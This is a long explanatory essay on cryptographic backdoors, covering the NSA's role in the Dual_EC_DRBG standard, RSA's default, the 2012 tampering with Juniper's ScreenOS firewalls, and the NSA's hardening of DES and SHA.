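NIST received Kristian Gjøsteen's paper on the generator's biased output in March 2006, three months before it published the standard. Gjøsteen called the practical impact modest but thought the flaw unacceptable in a generator whose greater assurance was supposed to justify its slowness. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko improved his attack in May.

The deadline for comments had been 1 February, but NIST considered comments that arrived on 3 February and 31 March, and it kept editing into May. Its later online collection of comments left both papers out. According to Felten, the NSA said the bias did not need fixing and NIST accepted this. Felten thought the NSA might have resisted outputting fewer bits because that would also have closed the trapdoor, but nobody has produced a document that gives the NSA's reasons.

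In August 2007 Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow took the warning to a wider audience in a short talk at Crypto, an annual conference in Santa Barbara. In their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, they pointed out that the standard did not state how Q was derived. Bruce Schneier described the problem in Wired that November and advised readers not to use the generator under any circumstances.

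NIST wrote to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and that it would not withdraw the generator. Preneel called this evasive. He thought NIST should have investigated who had generated P and Q and told the public. NIST already had Johnson's answer from three years earlier in its files, including his remark that he was not allowed to discuss the alternative. The X9 working group also decided to leave its standard unchanged.

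Kelsey later attributed the failure to four things:

- NIST relied on the NSA for knowledge of elliptic curves that it lacked.
- The editing committee was insular and ignored or played down criticism from outside.
- Dual_EC_DRBG had a champion on the committee, and members wanted existing products to comply with the standard.
- Poor records and project management allowed unresolved objections to get lost.

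Most cryptographers paid little attention to Dual_EC_DRBG after 2007 because they assumed that a slow, biased and suspicious generator had no future. Schneier was puzzled that the NSA had insisted on it. He thought it was too obvious to make sense as a trapdoor and too slow for anyone to use willingly. He also rejected compatibility as a reason, since swapping one generator for another is easy. But a company that sold encryption software could choose the generator for its customers, most of whom would never look at the setting.

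### RSA's default and the $10 million contract

The generator was available in dozens of products. A NIST list updated on 30 August 2013 contained 401 validated implementations of SP 800-90's algorithms, and 66 of them included Dual_EC_DRBG, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door*. Only six of those 66 offered no alternative. These figures count products that could use the generator, so they do not measure how many people used it.

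In December 2013 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default generator in BSAFE. Other companies built the BSAFE library into their products.

Within days, RSA denied ever entering into a contract with the intention of weakening its products. It neither confirmed nor denied the payment, saying that it did not disclose details of its dealings with customers. RSA said that it had chosen the generator in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in efforts to strengthen encryption, and had relied on NIST's judgement after concerns arose in 2007. The denial is compatible with the Reuters report, since a company can accept money to adopt an algorithm without knowing that it contains a trapdoor.

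If RSA had the date right, it adopted the generator about two years before NIST published the standard. Kelsey didn't name the vendor whose early product had discouraged the committee from replacing the points. If it was RSA, the deal would have helped keep the NSA's points in the standard as well as spreading the generator. RSA later relied on NIST, which had relied on the NSA, and Kelsey ended his 2013 slides with the question "Transitive trust?"

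### What the Snowden documents show

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian published articles on the NSA's efforts to defeat encryption, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The agency's code name for this work was Bullrun. One of the leaked documents described the "SIGINT Enabling" project, under which the agency tried to change commercial products so that it could read what they protected.

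Felten quotes that document's aims, which included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing standards for "commercial public key technologies". The changes would make systems exploitable, but to customers and other adversaries "the systems' security remains intact". This is the NOBUS idea, and a trapdoor like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG fits it closely. However, the quoted passages describe a general programme and do not mention Dual_EC_DRBG.

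Newspapers made the connection to Dual_EC_DRBG. The Times wrote that classified NSA memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered a weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers discovered in 2007. It added that the NSA had written the standard, pushed it on the international group and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse". The article did not name the generator, but the description matches no other standard, and the Times later named Dual_EC_DRBG.

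The reporters saw more of the memos than they quoted, so readers have to trust their interpretation. The phrase "appear to confirm" suggests that the memos fell short of an explicit admission. The article also wrongly said that ISO adopted the standard after NIST. That error doesn't affect the main claim, but it is a reason to distinguish the reporters' summary from the few words they quoted. Bernstein and colleagues presume that the "challenge in finesse" was the American replacement of ISO's draft, a move they considered rather blunt.

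### NIST's withdrawal and the outside review

On 10 September 2013 NIST strongly recommended that people stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the standard for comment. NIST concluded from the comments that the public had no confidence in the generator. It considered generating new points but decided to remove the generator instead. It published a draft of the standard without the generator in April 2014 and another that November, and said it did not intend to allow a transition period. NIST published the final version on 24 June 2015, almost eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

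Meanwhile, NIST's director had asked the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, an outside advisory body, to examine how NIST wrote its cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven experts, who by law had to report individually. They met NIST's staff in May 2014 and praised the staff's candour, but nobody from the NSA attended. The NSA was still reviewing its correspondence with NIST before release, and several of the experts had seen few or no original documents.

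They generally agreed that NIST had trusted the NSA too much, but they differed on what the NSA had done. Felten considered it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, though he thought NIST had sincerely believed there was none. Lipner found many process failures but no clear sign that either agency had deliberately tried to undermine the algorithm. He relied mainly on NIST's account, and noted that, to his knowledge, nobody had confirmed Snowden's allegations.

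Preneel described "clever manipulation of the standards processes by NSA". He called NIST negligent but lacked the information to decide whether it had been complicit. He could not rule out that someone had pressured NIST's staff, and he doubted that such pressure would have left a written record. The advisory committee concluded that NIST should be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

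### The NSA's account

In the May 2014 talk in which he challenged critics to demonstrate the attack, the retired NSA official Richard George also gave an innocent account of the generator's history. He said the agency wanted to use Dual_EC_DRBG itself and needed it in the standard to do so. He said he had told the people writing the standard that nobody else would use it because it was ugly and slow, and that other users could put in any parameters they wanted.

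This agrees with what NIST heard about the Defense Department, and it could explain why the NSA wanted particular points approved. But if the agency expected nobody else to use the generator, it had little reason to pay RSA to make it the default in a commercial library. George's remark about parameters also leaves out the validation rule. An agency that wanted the generator only for its own use would have lost nothing by letting NIST recommend a different Q to everyone else.

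Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, gave the agency's most considered public answer in a letter to the Notices of the American Mathematical Society in early 2015. He said the agency should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as researchers found that a trapdoor was possible, and called its failure to do so "regrettable". He wrote that the cost to the Defense Department of deploying a new algorithm had not been a good enough reason to continue. He supported NIST's decision to remove the generator but rejected the inference that the NSA had a broader plan to undermine internet encryption.

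Green objected that Wertheimer regretted only the NSA's continued support for the generator, not its inclusion in the standard. The objection is stronger because members of the X9 committee knew of the possible trapdoor in 2005. If the NSA had withdrawn its support then, it would have done so before NIST published the generator. In July 2015, months after the letter, Bernstein and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public comment from the NSA on the validation rule, its instruction to Johnson, the payment to RSA or its internal claims about weakening standards.

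### How strong is the case against the NSA?

| Claim | Best public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA supplied the generator and its points | Kelsey's presentations and NIST's statements to the outside experts | Established |
| Whoever chose Q could have kept d | The mathematics | Certain |
| The NSA opposed a safer way of choosing Q | Johnson's 2004 email | Strong, though second-hand |
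| The NSA had a programme to weaken commercial encryption | The leaked SIGINT Enabling document | Strong |
| The NSA paid RSA to make the generator its default | Reuters, citing unnamed sources | Probable, and RSA did not deny a payment |
| The NSA planted the trapdoor deliberately | The Times's account of the memos, together with the evidence above | Highly likely, but an inference |
| The NSA has d | No direct public evidence | A further inference |
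| The NSA used d to read messages | No public evidence for the official points | Unknown |

The NSA let the Defense Department use the generator, which is compatible with both an innocent explanation and a deliberate backdoor. This is the best argument in the agency's favor, because knowingly weakening the military communications it was responsible for protecting would have been a serious risk. But under NOBUS ("nobody but us") reasoning, that risk would have seemed small as long as the agency expected to keep d secret.

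The defence that the NSA did not know about the weakness is less convincing. According to Wikipedia's timeline of the generator, Adam Young and Moti Yung had published a way to build this general kind of backdoor in 1997. The NSA employed many specialists in elliptic curves, and by 2005 other people had pointed out the problem in this design. The agency might have generated Q carelessly and then defended it out of bureaucratic stubbornness. That would explain its concern for existing devices, but not why, if Johnson's email is accurate, it told him not to discuss the safer method.

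It is harder to establish whether the NSA has d. Someone who generated Q from a random number could have destroyed that number immediately. Schneier pointed out in 2007 that an individual employee might have kept it without the agency's knowledge, or that nobody might have it. Because the NSA chose a secret method instead of a published seed, it could not prove that it had destroyed the number. If the agency does have d, it has strong reason to hide that, so the lack of public proof is little evidence either way.

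## What happened when the constant was changed in Juniper's firewalls?

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. A firewall controls what traffic may enter a network. NetScreen devices also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic sent over the internet between, say, two branches of a bank. More than three years earlier, somebody had replaced the constant Q in ScreenOS's version of Dual_EC_DRBG. Anyone who knew the number d for the new Q could decrypt VPN connections.

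Juniper explained very little, so outsiders worked out the rest from the software. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) give the fullest account in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, and first presented it at a peer-reviewed conference in 2016. They reverse-engineered dozens of ScreenOS releases from nearly a decade and tested their conclusions on a real device. The intruder's change was tiny, but it was so damaging because of several larger changes in 2008, which, as far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made.

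### Two safeguards on paper

ScreenOS 6.2, released in October 2008, was the first version to use Dual_EC_DRBG. In October 2013, after NIST had told people to stop using the generator, Juniper published a support article to reassure its customers. It said that ScreenOS used its own points instead of the ones NIST recommended, and that it passed the output through a second generator, ANSI X9.31, which supplied the random numbers the software used.

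The first safeguard, Juniper's own Q, would defeat an attacker who knew d for the NSA's Q. It would defeat every attacker only if Juniper had chosen its Q in a way that left nobody knowing the matching d, and Juniper has never explained how it chose. The second safeguard, X9.31, should have worked no matter who chose Q, because the trapdoor attack needs raw output and X9.31 would have hidden it.

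### The loop that never ran

ScreenOS produced random numbers 32 bytes at a time. X9.31 makes only 8 bytes per step, so the program was meant to run it four times in a loop, using a counter to keep track. Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed what happened instead:

1. The main routine set the counter to 0 and called a second routine to give X9.31 a new starting point.
2. The second routine had Dual_EC_DRBG write 32 bytes into a shared area of memory. It copied 8 of them into X9.31's seed and 24 into its key, then set the counter to 32.
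3. The main routine reached the loop, which should have overwritten the shared area with X9.31's output for as long as the counter was 31 or less.
4. The counter was already 32, so the loop did not run. The rest of ScreenOS picked up the 32 raw bytes from Dual_EC_DRBG as if they were finished random numbers.

ScreenOS 6.1 did not have this problem. Only the main routine could change its counter. Version 6.1 also gave X9.31 a new starting point only once every 10,000 calls, while 6.2 did so on every call. If 6.2 had kept the old schedule, the faulty counter would have exposed raw output only occasionally.

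The error is easy to miss because each routine looks reasonable when read alone. Several experienced researchers suspected a bug there but failed to find it before Willem Pinckaers did, days after Juniper's announcement. *On Juniper backdoor* (2015), a post on Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, pointed out that the bug was in versions from both before and after the unauthorised code. An accredited laboratory had also missed it when evaluating ScreenOS against US government standards. The product was certified with X9.31 as its generator, although X9.31 never produced a number in the default configuration.

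### Longer nonces, generated first

Raw output is useful to an eavesdropper only if the device sends enough of it in public. Two devices that set up a VPN follow a protocol called Internet Key Exchange (IKE), which uses a method known as Diffie–Hellman to give them a shared secret. Each device picks a private number and sends the other a public value calculated from it. Each then calculates the secret from its own private number and the other's public value. Each device also sends a nonce, a random number that makes the session unique. ScreenOS took both the nonce and the private number from the same generator.

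ScreenOS 6.1 used a 20-byte nonce. If that version had used Dual_EC_DRBG, an eavesdropper would have been missing 12 of the 32 bytes of a point's x-coordinate, which leaves 2⁹⁶ possibilities. Version 6.2 lengthened the nonce to 32 bytes, exactly the length the basic attack requires, which cut the possibilities to 65,536. Checkoway and colleagues consider the attack impractical with fewer than about 26 bytes. The IKE standard allows nonces of 8 to 256 bytes, but a scan of the internet found that most devices used 20. The researchers knew of no cryptographic benefit from using more.

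The order in which the firewall generated its numbers also mattered, because the trapdoor only reveals later output. An eavesdropper can break a connection from its own traffic alone only if the firewall generated the nonce before the private number. Although the code that assembles the message handles the private number first, version 6.2 made the attack possible through another change. To make connections faster, it began preparing nonces in advance, and it filled the queue of nonces before the queue of private numbers.

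Suppose a firewall has one VPN configuration. When it starts, it stores the generator's outputs 1 to 4 as nonces and outputs 5 and 6 as private numbers. The first connection uses output 1 as its nonce and output 5 as its private number, so the eavesdropper recovers the generator's state from output 1 and calculates forward to output 5. The firewall refills the queues with outputs 7 and 8, and the next connection uses outputs 2 and 6.

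A burst of connections could empty the queues and disrupt this order. The eavesdropper would then need a nonce from an earlier connection. Someone tapping the line next to the firewall would have many of these, but someone watching a single remote user might not.

Once the eavesdropper has the private number, whether they can decrypt the connection depends on the version of IKE and how the two devices prove their identities. In the first version, if the devices use digital signatures, the eavesdropper can compute the keys without anything more. If they use a shared password, the eavesdropper needs that too, because it helps to make the keys. A strong password would keep the session safe, but many real ones are weak, and an attacker can test guesses against a recording. Another option, rarely discussed, encrypts the nonces and prevents the attack. The second version of IKE uses the password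 differently, so the attack works however the devices identify themselves.

### The swap of 2012

Checkoway and colleagues dated the changes from file dates, release notes and Juniper's website, which do not agree exactly.

| Date | ScreenOS version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | 6.2 | Juniper adds Dual_EC_DRBG with its own Q, the faulty loop, 32-byte nonces and the nonce queue |
| August 2012 | 6.3.0r12 | First 6.3 release with the intruder's Q |
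| September 2012 | 6.2.0r15 | First 6.2 release with the intruder's Q |
| April 2013 | 6.3.0r17 | First release with the secret administrator password |
| December 2015 | Patched releases of 6.2 and 6.3 | Juniper restores its own Q and removes the password |
| April 2016 | 6.3.0r22 | Juniper removes Dual_EC_DRBG and X9.31 |

In 2012 the intruder changed two values, the x-coordinate of Q and the expected result of a self-test. ScreenOS checked Dual_EC_DRBG by running it from a fixed starting point and comparing the output with a stored answer. A new Q gives a different output, so the intruder had to replace the stored answer too for the firewall to pass the test.

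After the change, anyone who knew d for the new Q could decrypt the updated firewalls' VPN traffic, and knowing d for Juniper's Q no longer helped. No outsider could have noticed the change from the devices' output. Juniper did not notice either, and in 2013 it assured customers that ScreenOS used points Juniper had generated itself, while it was shipping firewalls with the intruder's Q.

The administrator password was a separate backdoor written into the login code. Anyone who typed it over SSH or Telnet, two common ways of operating a device remotely, gained full control of the firewall. According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), the intruders had disguised it as debugging code. The backdoor affected only versions 6.3.0r17 to 6.3.0r20.

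To use the password backdoor, an intruder had to connect to the firewall, which left a small record in its logs, though Juniper warned that a skilled intruder could delete it. The password also worked for anyone who learned it, and a researcher made it public three days after Juniper's announcement. The new Q let the intruder read intercepted traffic without connecting to the firewall, and publishing Q did not reveal d, the secret number needed to exploit it.

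### Testing the attack on a real firewall

Checkoway and colleagues made the same kind of change as the intruder on a device of their own, because they did not know the intruder's d and so could not decrypt real victims' traffic. They bought a Juniper Secure Services Gateway 550M, generated a Q for which they knew d, and put it into version 6.3.0r12 of the device's software. They also had to change the self-test's stored answer and a simple checksum on the software. They did not need to forge a digital signature, because the device had no certificate installed for checking it.

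The researchers set up three VPN gateways on the device. One used IKEv1 with a shared password, one used IKEv1 with a 1024-bit RSA signing certificate, and one used IKEv2 with a shared password. They connected to each with strongSwan, an ordinary VPN program, and recorded the traffic. For each connection, they used only its own packets to recover the generator's state and the session keys, and then decrypted the traffic.

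The researchers reported no running time or cost. The main search is the same size as the basic search in the 2014 experiments on web encryption, which took seconds, so the computation was probably quick. Guessing an unknown password would take longer, but the researchers had set the passwords themselves. The experiment proves that someone who knew d for the installed Q could have read VPN traffic, but not that anyone did.

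### Juniper's disclosure and patches

Bob Worrall, Juniper's chief information officer, announced the discovery on 17 December 2015 in *Important Announcement about ScreenOS* (Worrall, 2015). He credited an internal code review and said that the company had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws. That was weak reassurance, because customers had no way to detect the decryption of their VPN traffic, as Juniper conceded in its technical bulletin (Juniper Networks, 2015). They also had no workaround for the VPN flaw, though they could reduce the danger from the password by restricting who could reach the login page. At first Juniper did not distinguish between the two flaws. It separated them on 18 December and published the exact versions affected by each on 20 December.

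The first patches restored Juniper's old Q but kept Dual_EC_DRBG and the faulty loop, so ScreenOS was back to how it had been between 2008 and 2012. Its VPNs were safe from eavesdroppers only if nobody knew d for Juniper's Q.

Researchers and reporters pressed the point, and on 8 January 2016 Juniper changed course and promised to replace Dual_EC_DRBG and the X9.31 generator in the first half of the year. In *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products*, Worrall (2016) still denied that the continued use of Dual_EC_DRBG had left the VPN flaw open. He said that the generator with Juniper's own points was good enough "notwithstanding issues" with X9.31. He was right that the patches locked out the intruder who had changed Q, but customers still had to take Juniper's word about its own Q, without evidence.

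Juniper kept the promise in April. CISA's *Juniper Releases Update for ScreenOS* (2016) advised users to install version 6.3.0r22, and Threatpost's *Juniper Completes Removal of Dual EC* confirms that Juniper had removed both generators.

### Why Juniper used the generator

The best explanation so far is that the Pentagon asked for it. The evidence comes mostly from people whom reporters did not name.

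Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that it had added Dual_EC_DRBG "at the request of a customer". According to SecurityWeek, the company would not say whether the customer was a US government agency, and said that nobody involved in the decision still worked there. Schneier (2020), in *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products*, quotes a Reuters report in which researchers reasoned that the customer must have been an American agency, because nobody else was known to have insisted on the generator. He wrote that the report contained "lots of unsubstantiated claims and innuendo".

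A year later, Bloomberg published a more specific account from a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees. They said that the Defense Department had insisted on Dual_EC_DRBG and made some future contracts depend on it. Pentagon officials visited Juniper's headquarters at least once a year to review planned upgrades with NetScreen's senior engineers. By this account, some engineers knew that the generator was slow and that experts suspected a backdoor, but went ahead because NIST had approved it and a large customer wanted it. The four sources had attended the meetings or been briefed on them. The Pentagon declined to discuss its dealings with Juniper.

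The account is consistent with what NIST and Richard George, the retired NSA official, said about the Defense Department's own use of the generator. Like their statements, it does not establish the motive.

### Was Juniper's own Q a trapdoor?

If the NSA wanted to read NetScreen traffic using the d for its own published Q, Juniper's use of a different Q prevented this. Juniper's engineers may have distrusted the published point and picked another in good faith. Alternatively, someone at Juniper may have picked a Q for which they knew d, or an outside body may have supplied such a point.

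*Juniper Networks will drop code tied to National Security Agency* (Menn, 2016) quotes a similar conjecture by Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute. Weaver considered the NSA a logical suspect, but thought other countries' agencies or skilled hackers might have displaced it in 2012 and 2014.

The main argument for suspicion is how well the 2008 changes fit together. The same release added a new generator with a possible trapdoor, a bug that exposed the generator's output, nonces long enough to reveal it, and a queue that usually put the nonce first. Checkoway and colleagues found that the attack needed all of these except the queue, which only made it possible to break a connection in isolation.

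Each change also has an ordinary explanation. Engineers who had rewritten the generator to produce 32 bytes at a time might simply have used all 32 for the nonce. Preparing nonces in advance saves time. Sharing variables between routines is poor practice, but programmers do it often, and Checkoway and colleagues suggest that the government's certification rules encouraged it to some extent. No one can tell from the software alone which explanation is right. The researchers thought Juniper's emails, bug reports and records of code changes might show this, but Juniper has not released them.

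A 2011 Snowden document described by Bloomberg shows that GCHQ had secret ways into at least 13 models of NetScreen firewall, and that the NSA knew. The document proves that both agencies were interested in the devices, but it is weak evidence of whether either could use Q to decrypt VPN traffic. An agency that could already decrypt the traffic might still want to get inside the firewalls, though less than one that could not.

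### Who changed it?

In a letter to Congress, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" without naming the country. In a Reuters report that Schneier quotes, two people familiar with the case said investigators had concluded that the Chinese government was responsible, but the two would not describe the evidence.

Bloomberg identified the hackers as APT 5, a group it links to the Chinese government. Its sources were two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document its reporters reviewed. According to these sources, in 2012 the hackers stole a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer, then returned and broke into the server where Juniper prepared new versions for release. Juniper discovered the theft but mistook it for an attempt to steal trade secrets. It told the FBI and the Defense Department about the break-in and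 played down its importance.

Juniper later hired Mandiant, a company that investigates computer break-ins. Bloomberg's sources say the investigation identified APT 5. Mandiant declined to comment. China's foreign ministry objected to "arbitrary labeling" without conclusive evidence and accused the United States of large-scale hacking.

An internal document makes the attribution to China stronger than an ordinary anonymous one, but nobody has published the document or the technical evidence behind it. Bloomberg also dates the password backdoor to 2014, while Checkoway and colleagues found it in a version of the software they date to April 2013. This discrepancy is a reason not to rely on every date in Bloomberg's account, but it does not undermine the attribution. It is reasonable to treat Chinese responsibility as probable.

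### What Congress asked

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, led the attempts to get an official explanation. On 10 June 2020 he and other members of Congress wrote to Juniper to ask what had come of its investigation. Brian Martin, the company's general counsel, replied on 17 July. He said that Juniper relied heavily on NIST's standards and "does not and will not deploy backdoors". He confirmed that the attacker had been able to review and change the ScreenOS source code, and said that Juniper had reported the attack to the FBI. He did not mention a customer's request or explain where Juniper's Q came from.

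Martin also wrote that "the intrusion was neither caused nor aided" by Dual_EC_DRBG. In CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*, Green called this technically true, because the hackers had not used the generator to break into Juniper. He added that the statement obscured how, once inside, they altered the generator so they could spy on Juniper's customers.

*Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020), a Reuters report reprinted in Claims Journal, says Juniper told members of Congress in July 2020 that a national government had converted a mechanism first created by the NSA. Martin's letter also attributes the intrusion to a state, but it does not call Dual_EC_DRBG a backdoor or say that the NSA made it. Reuters may have been describing another statement or paraphrasing the letter loosely.

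NSA officials told Wyden's staff in 2018 that the agency had written a "lessons learned" report. When his office asked for a copy, the NSA said it could not find one, according to his spokesman, Keith Chu. Reuters says the report covered the Juniper incident and others, while the members of Congress described it as a report on the Dual_EC_DRBG algorithm. Nobody outside the agency is known to have seen it.

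In January 2021, soon after the discovery that hackers had put malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, another government supplier, Wyden and several colleagues wrote to the NSA. *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*, from the Office of Rep. Stephen Lynch, lists their questions. They asked whether the NSA had known of a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG when it submitted the algorithm to NIST. They also asked whether it had asked Juniper to adopt the algorithm, different values of P and Q, or Extended Random, the proposal that would have exposed more random data in web connections. Another question was what law would allow the agency to put a weakness into an approved algorithm and hide it from NIST. That September, Wyden told Bloomberg that the NSA had refused to answer his questions about its reported role.

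### Changing the lock

Checkoway and colleagues compare ScreenOS to an "exceptional access" system, which lets authorised officials decrypt data while keeping everyone else out. In this comparison Q is the lock and d is the key. The intruder at Juniper changed the lock, and so did not need to steal the key, which is the danger critics of such systems have usually warned about.

This is a problem for NOBUS, the belief that only one agency can exploit a weakness. An agency that plants a trapdoor can estimate how long the discrete logarithm problem will stay hard, and it can guard d as carefully as it likes. It may be right that both are safe, and there is no sign that anyone has calculated or stolen d for Juniper's original Q. But access through the trapdoor also depended on the security of Juniper's build server, which the agency did not run.

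A defender of NOBUS could reply that an intruder who can rewrite a product's source code can put a backdoor into anything, and the password backdoor, which did not depend on Dual_EC_DRBG, supports this. But Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding a decryption capability to a product without one generally takes a series of invasive changes, each of which someone might notice. ScreenOS already exposed raw Dual_EC_DRBG output in public, so the intruder had to replace only a constant and a stored test answer. The intruder in effect acquired a NOBUS capability, a means of decryption that was passive, almost invisible and exclusive to them.

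It is also possible that nobody ever knew d for Juniper's original Q. In that case no agency lost anything in 2012, and the incident is weaker evidence about the NSA's judgement than critics suppose. The danger to customers was the same, because the substitution worked whether or not anyone knew the original d. If the NSA did know it, the agency would have found that it stopped working on updated firewalls, and would have had to choose between warning Juniper, which might have revealed its own access, and leaving American users exposed. There is no public evidence that the NSA ever faced this choice.

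The Juniper case shows that an agency's exclusive access to a backdoor can end without a failure in the mathematics or in the agency's own security. It does not quite prove what Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Bloomberg, that no backdoor exists "that only the U.S. government can exploit", because it involved a new key and not the old one.

The American government was among those at risk because it used NetScreen firewalls. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Defense Department had insisted on the component that foreign hackers later used against Juniper's customers. By 2021, no victims other than Juniper were publicly known. Because the decryption leaves no trace on the firewall, the department may never learn whether the intruders read its traffic.

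## When have intelligence agencies strengthened what they vouched for?

The NSA has also made encryption stronger, sometimes while refusing to explain what it was doing, so Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG can't show how often an intelligence agency's advice on encryption is bad. The best-documented case is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted for unclassified data in 1977.

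### How the NSA certified DES

The National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, invited cipher designs in 1973 and again in 1974. IBM submitted one developed from its work on cash machines. The bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate it, much as NIST relied on the agency for elliptic curves thirty years later.

DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key. It splits each block in half and runs 16 rounds. Each round combines one half with some key bits, looks up the result in eight fixed tables called S-boxes, and adds the output to the other half. Each S-box takes six bits and returns four. Coppersmith (1994), who was on the IBM team that designed the S-boxes, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that without them the cipher would consist of simple sums of bits and would be easy to break.

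IBM published the S-boxes but not its reasons for choosing them. At a workshop in September 1977, critics complained that they couldn't fully assess the cipher without those reasons. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had revealed something sensitive, and that the agency had asked it not to discuss this in public. Some critics suspected that the NSA had put a trapdoor in the S-boxes and forced IBM to shorten the key.

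The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated and rejected the charge that the NSA had tampered with DES. According to the committee's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough, "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, and certified that, to the best of its knowledge, the final algorithm had no statistical or mathematical weaknesses. DES therefore comes much closer than Crypto AG or Dual_EC_DRBG to an agency certifying somebody else's design. But the full study was classified, so outsiders had to trust the committee's conclusion as well as the NSA's.

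### The attack that the S-boxes resisted

Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Biham and Shamir, published a code-breaking method called differential cryptanalysis. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* reports that it took a few minutes on a personal computer to break a version of DES with eight rounds instead of the full 16. The method could break versions with up to 15 rounds faster than trying every key.

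The attack compares the encryption of two messages that differ in a known way. Suppose the bits headed for an S-box are 010011 in one message and 100111 in the other, a difference of 110100. DES first adds six secret key bits to each. If those are 101101, the S-box receives 111110 and 001010, which also differ by 110100. The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs without knowing the key.

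Some differences in the output are then more likely than others. In the first S-box, an input difference of 110100 produces an output difference of 0010 for eight of the 32 possible pairs, whereas an even spread would give two. An attacker who sees 0010 knows that only 16 of the 64 possible inputs could have caused it, which leaves 16 candidates for the six key bits. Further pairs of messages narrow down the candidates.

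In the full 16-round cipher, the attacker can't see the inputs and outputs of the middle rounds, so they have to guess a pattern of differences through most of the rounds and encrypt enough pairs for one to follow it. IBM's rules for the S-boxes made any given pair very unlikely to do so. No input difference to an S-box could produce a particular output difference more than a quarter of the time, and other rules forced a pattern through at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. Over 12 rounds that is about 19 S-boxes, so at most one pair in 4¹⁹, or 275 billion, would follow the pattern. This treats the S-boxes as independent, which Coppersmith admits is a simplification. Biham and Shamir's best attack on the full cipher needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the secret key.

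IBM's designers knew about the method by 1974. Coppersmith explains that they kept quiet because, after discussions with the NSA, they concluded that publishing the design rules would reveal the method and deprive the United States of an advantage over other countries. The undisclosed rules strengthened the cipher, although keeping them secret had looked like evidence of a trapdoor.

It's less clear who deserves the credit. A reader's comment on LWN (2025), a Linux news site, repeats the popular account that the NSA insisted on the change that protected DES. Coppersmith describes the work as IBM's, with technical advice from the NSA. At the least, the agency knew of a powerful attack and approved a public standard that resisted it. It also left other designers unaware of the danger. Academics later used the same attack to break FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

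### The 56-bit key

According to an account quoted in Wikipedia's article on DES, a copy of which is in the digital library SolarSPELL, the NSA worked with IBM to strengthen DES against everything except brute force, which means trying every key. But the agency also tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, which would have made brute force easier. They compromised on 56.

Each bit removed from a key halves the work of trying every possible key. At a workshop in 1976, most participants thought a special machine costing $10 million to $12 million could try all the 56-bit keys in six months to ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The table applies his estimate to the other two key lengths.

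| Key length | Possible keys | Time for a machine that tries all 56-bit keys in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | Under 6 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 1 day |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 256 days |

The Senate committee reported that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be more than adequate for at least five to ten years. They were right, but people kept using DES for much longer. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. Richard George, who had worked on one of the NSA's evaluation teams, told Route Fifty (*NSA reveals its secret*, 2011) that the evaluators had never expected DES to last so long and had therefore made no provision for lengthening the key. Users extended its life by encrypting three times, a method known as Triple DES,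 until the Advanced Encryption Standard began to replace it in 2001.

The two halves of the NSA's advice complemented each other. Good S-boxes blocked shortcuts that would have helped any rival with talented mathematicians. An attacker then had to try the keys one by one, and the short key made this affordable first for whoever had the most money to spend on computers, which in the 1970s was probably the NSA. This is NOBUS reasoning based on cost, though no public document shows that the agency had it in mind. The NSA could not hide the weakness as the holder of a trapdoor can, because anyone could count the key's bits and work out the price of an attack.

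### A hash function and a Windows flaw

In the 1990s the NSA again changed a standard without explaining why. It had designed the Secure Hash Algorithm, which NIST published in 1993. A hash function has to make it impractical to find two inputs that give the same result, since a forger could otherwise swap one document for another without invalidating its digital signature. The NSA soon announced that it had found a flaw, and in 1995 NIST published a corrected version, SHA-1. The correction added one step, which shifted some bits by one place. In 1998 two French cryptographers found a way to produce matching inputs for the original in about 2⁶¹ steps. Brute force would take about 2⁸⁰, half a million times as many. Their attack did not work on SHA-1, although other researchers eventually broke that too, producing an actual pair of matching inputs in 2017.

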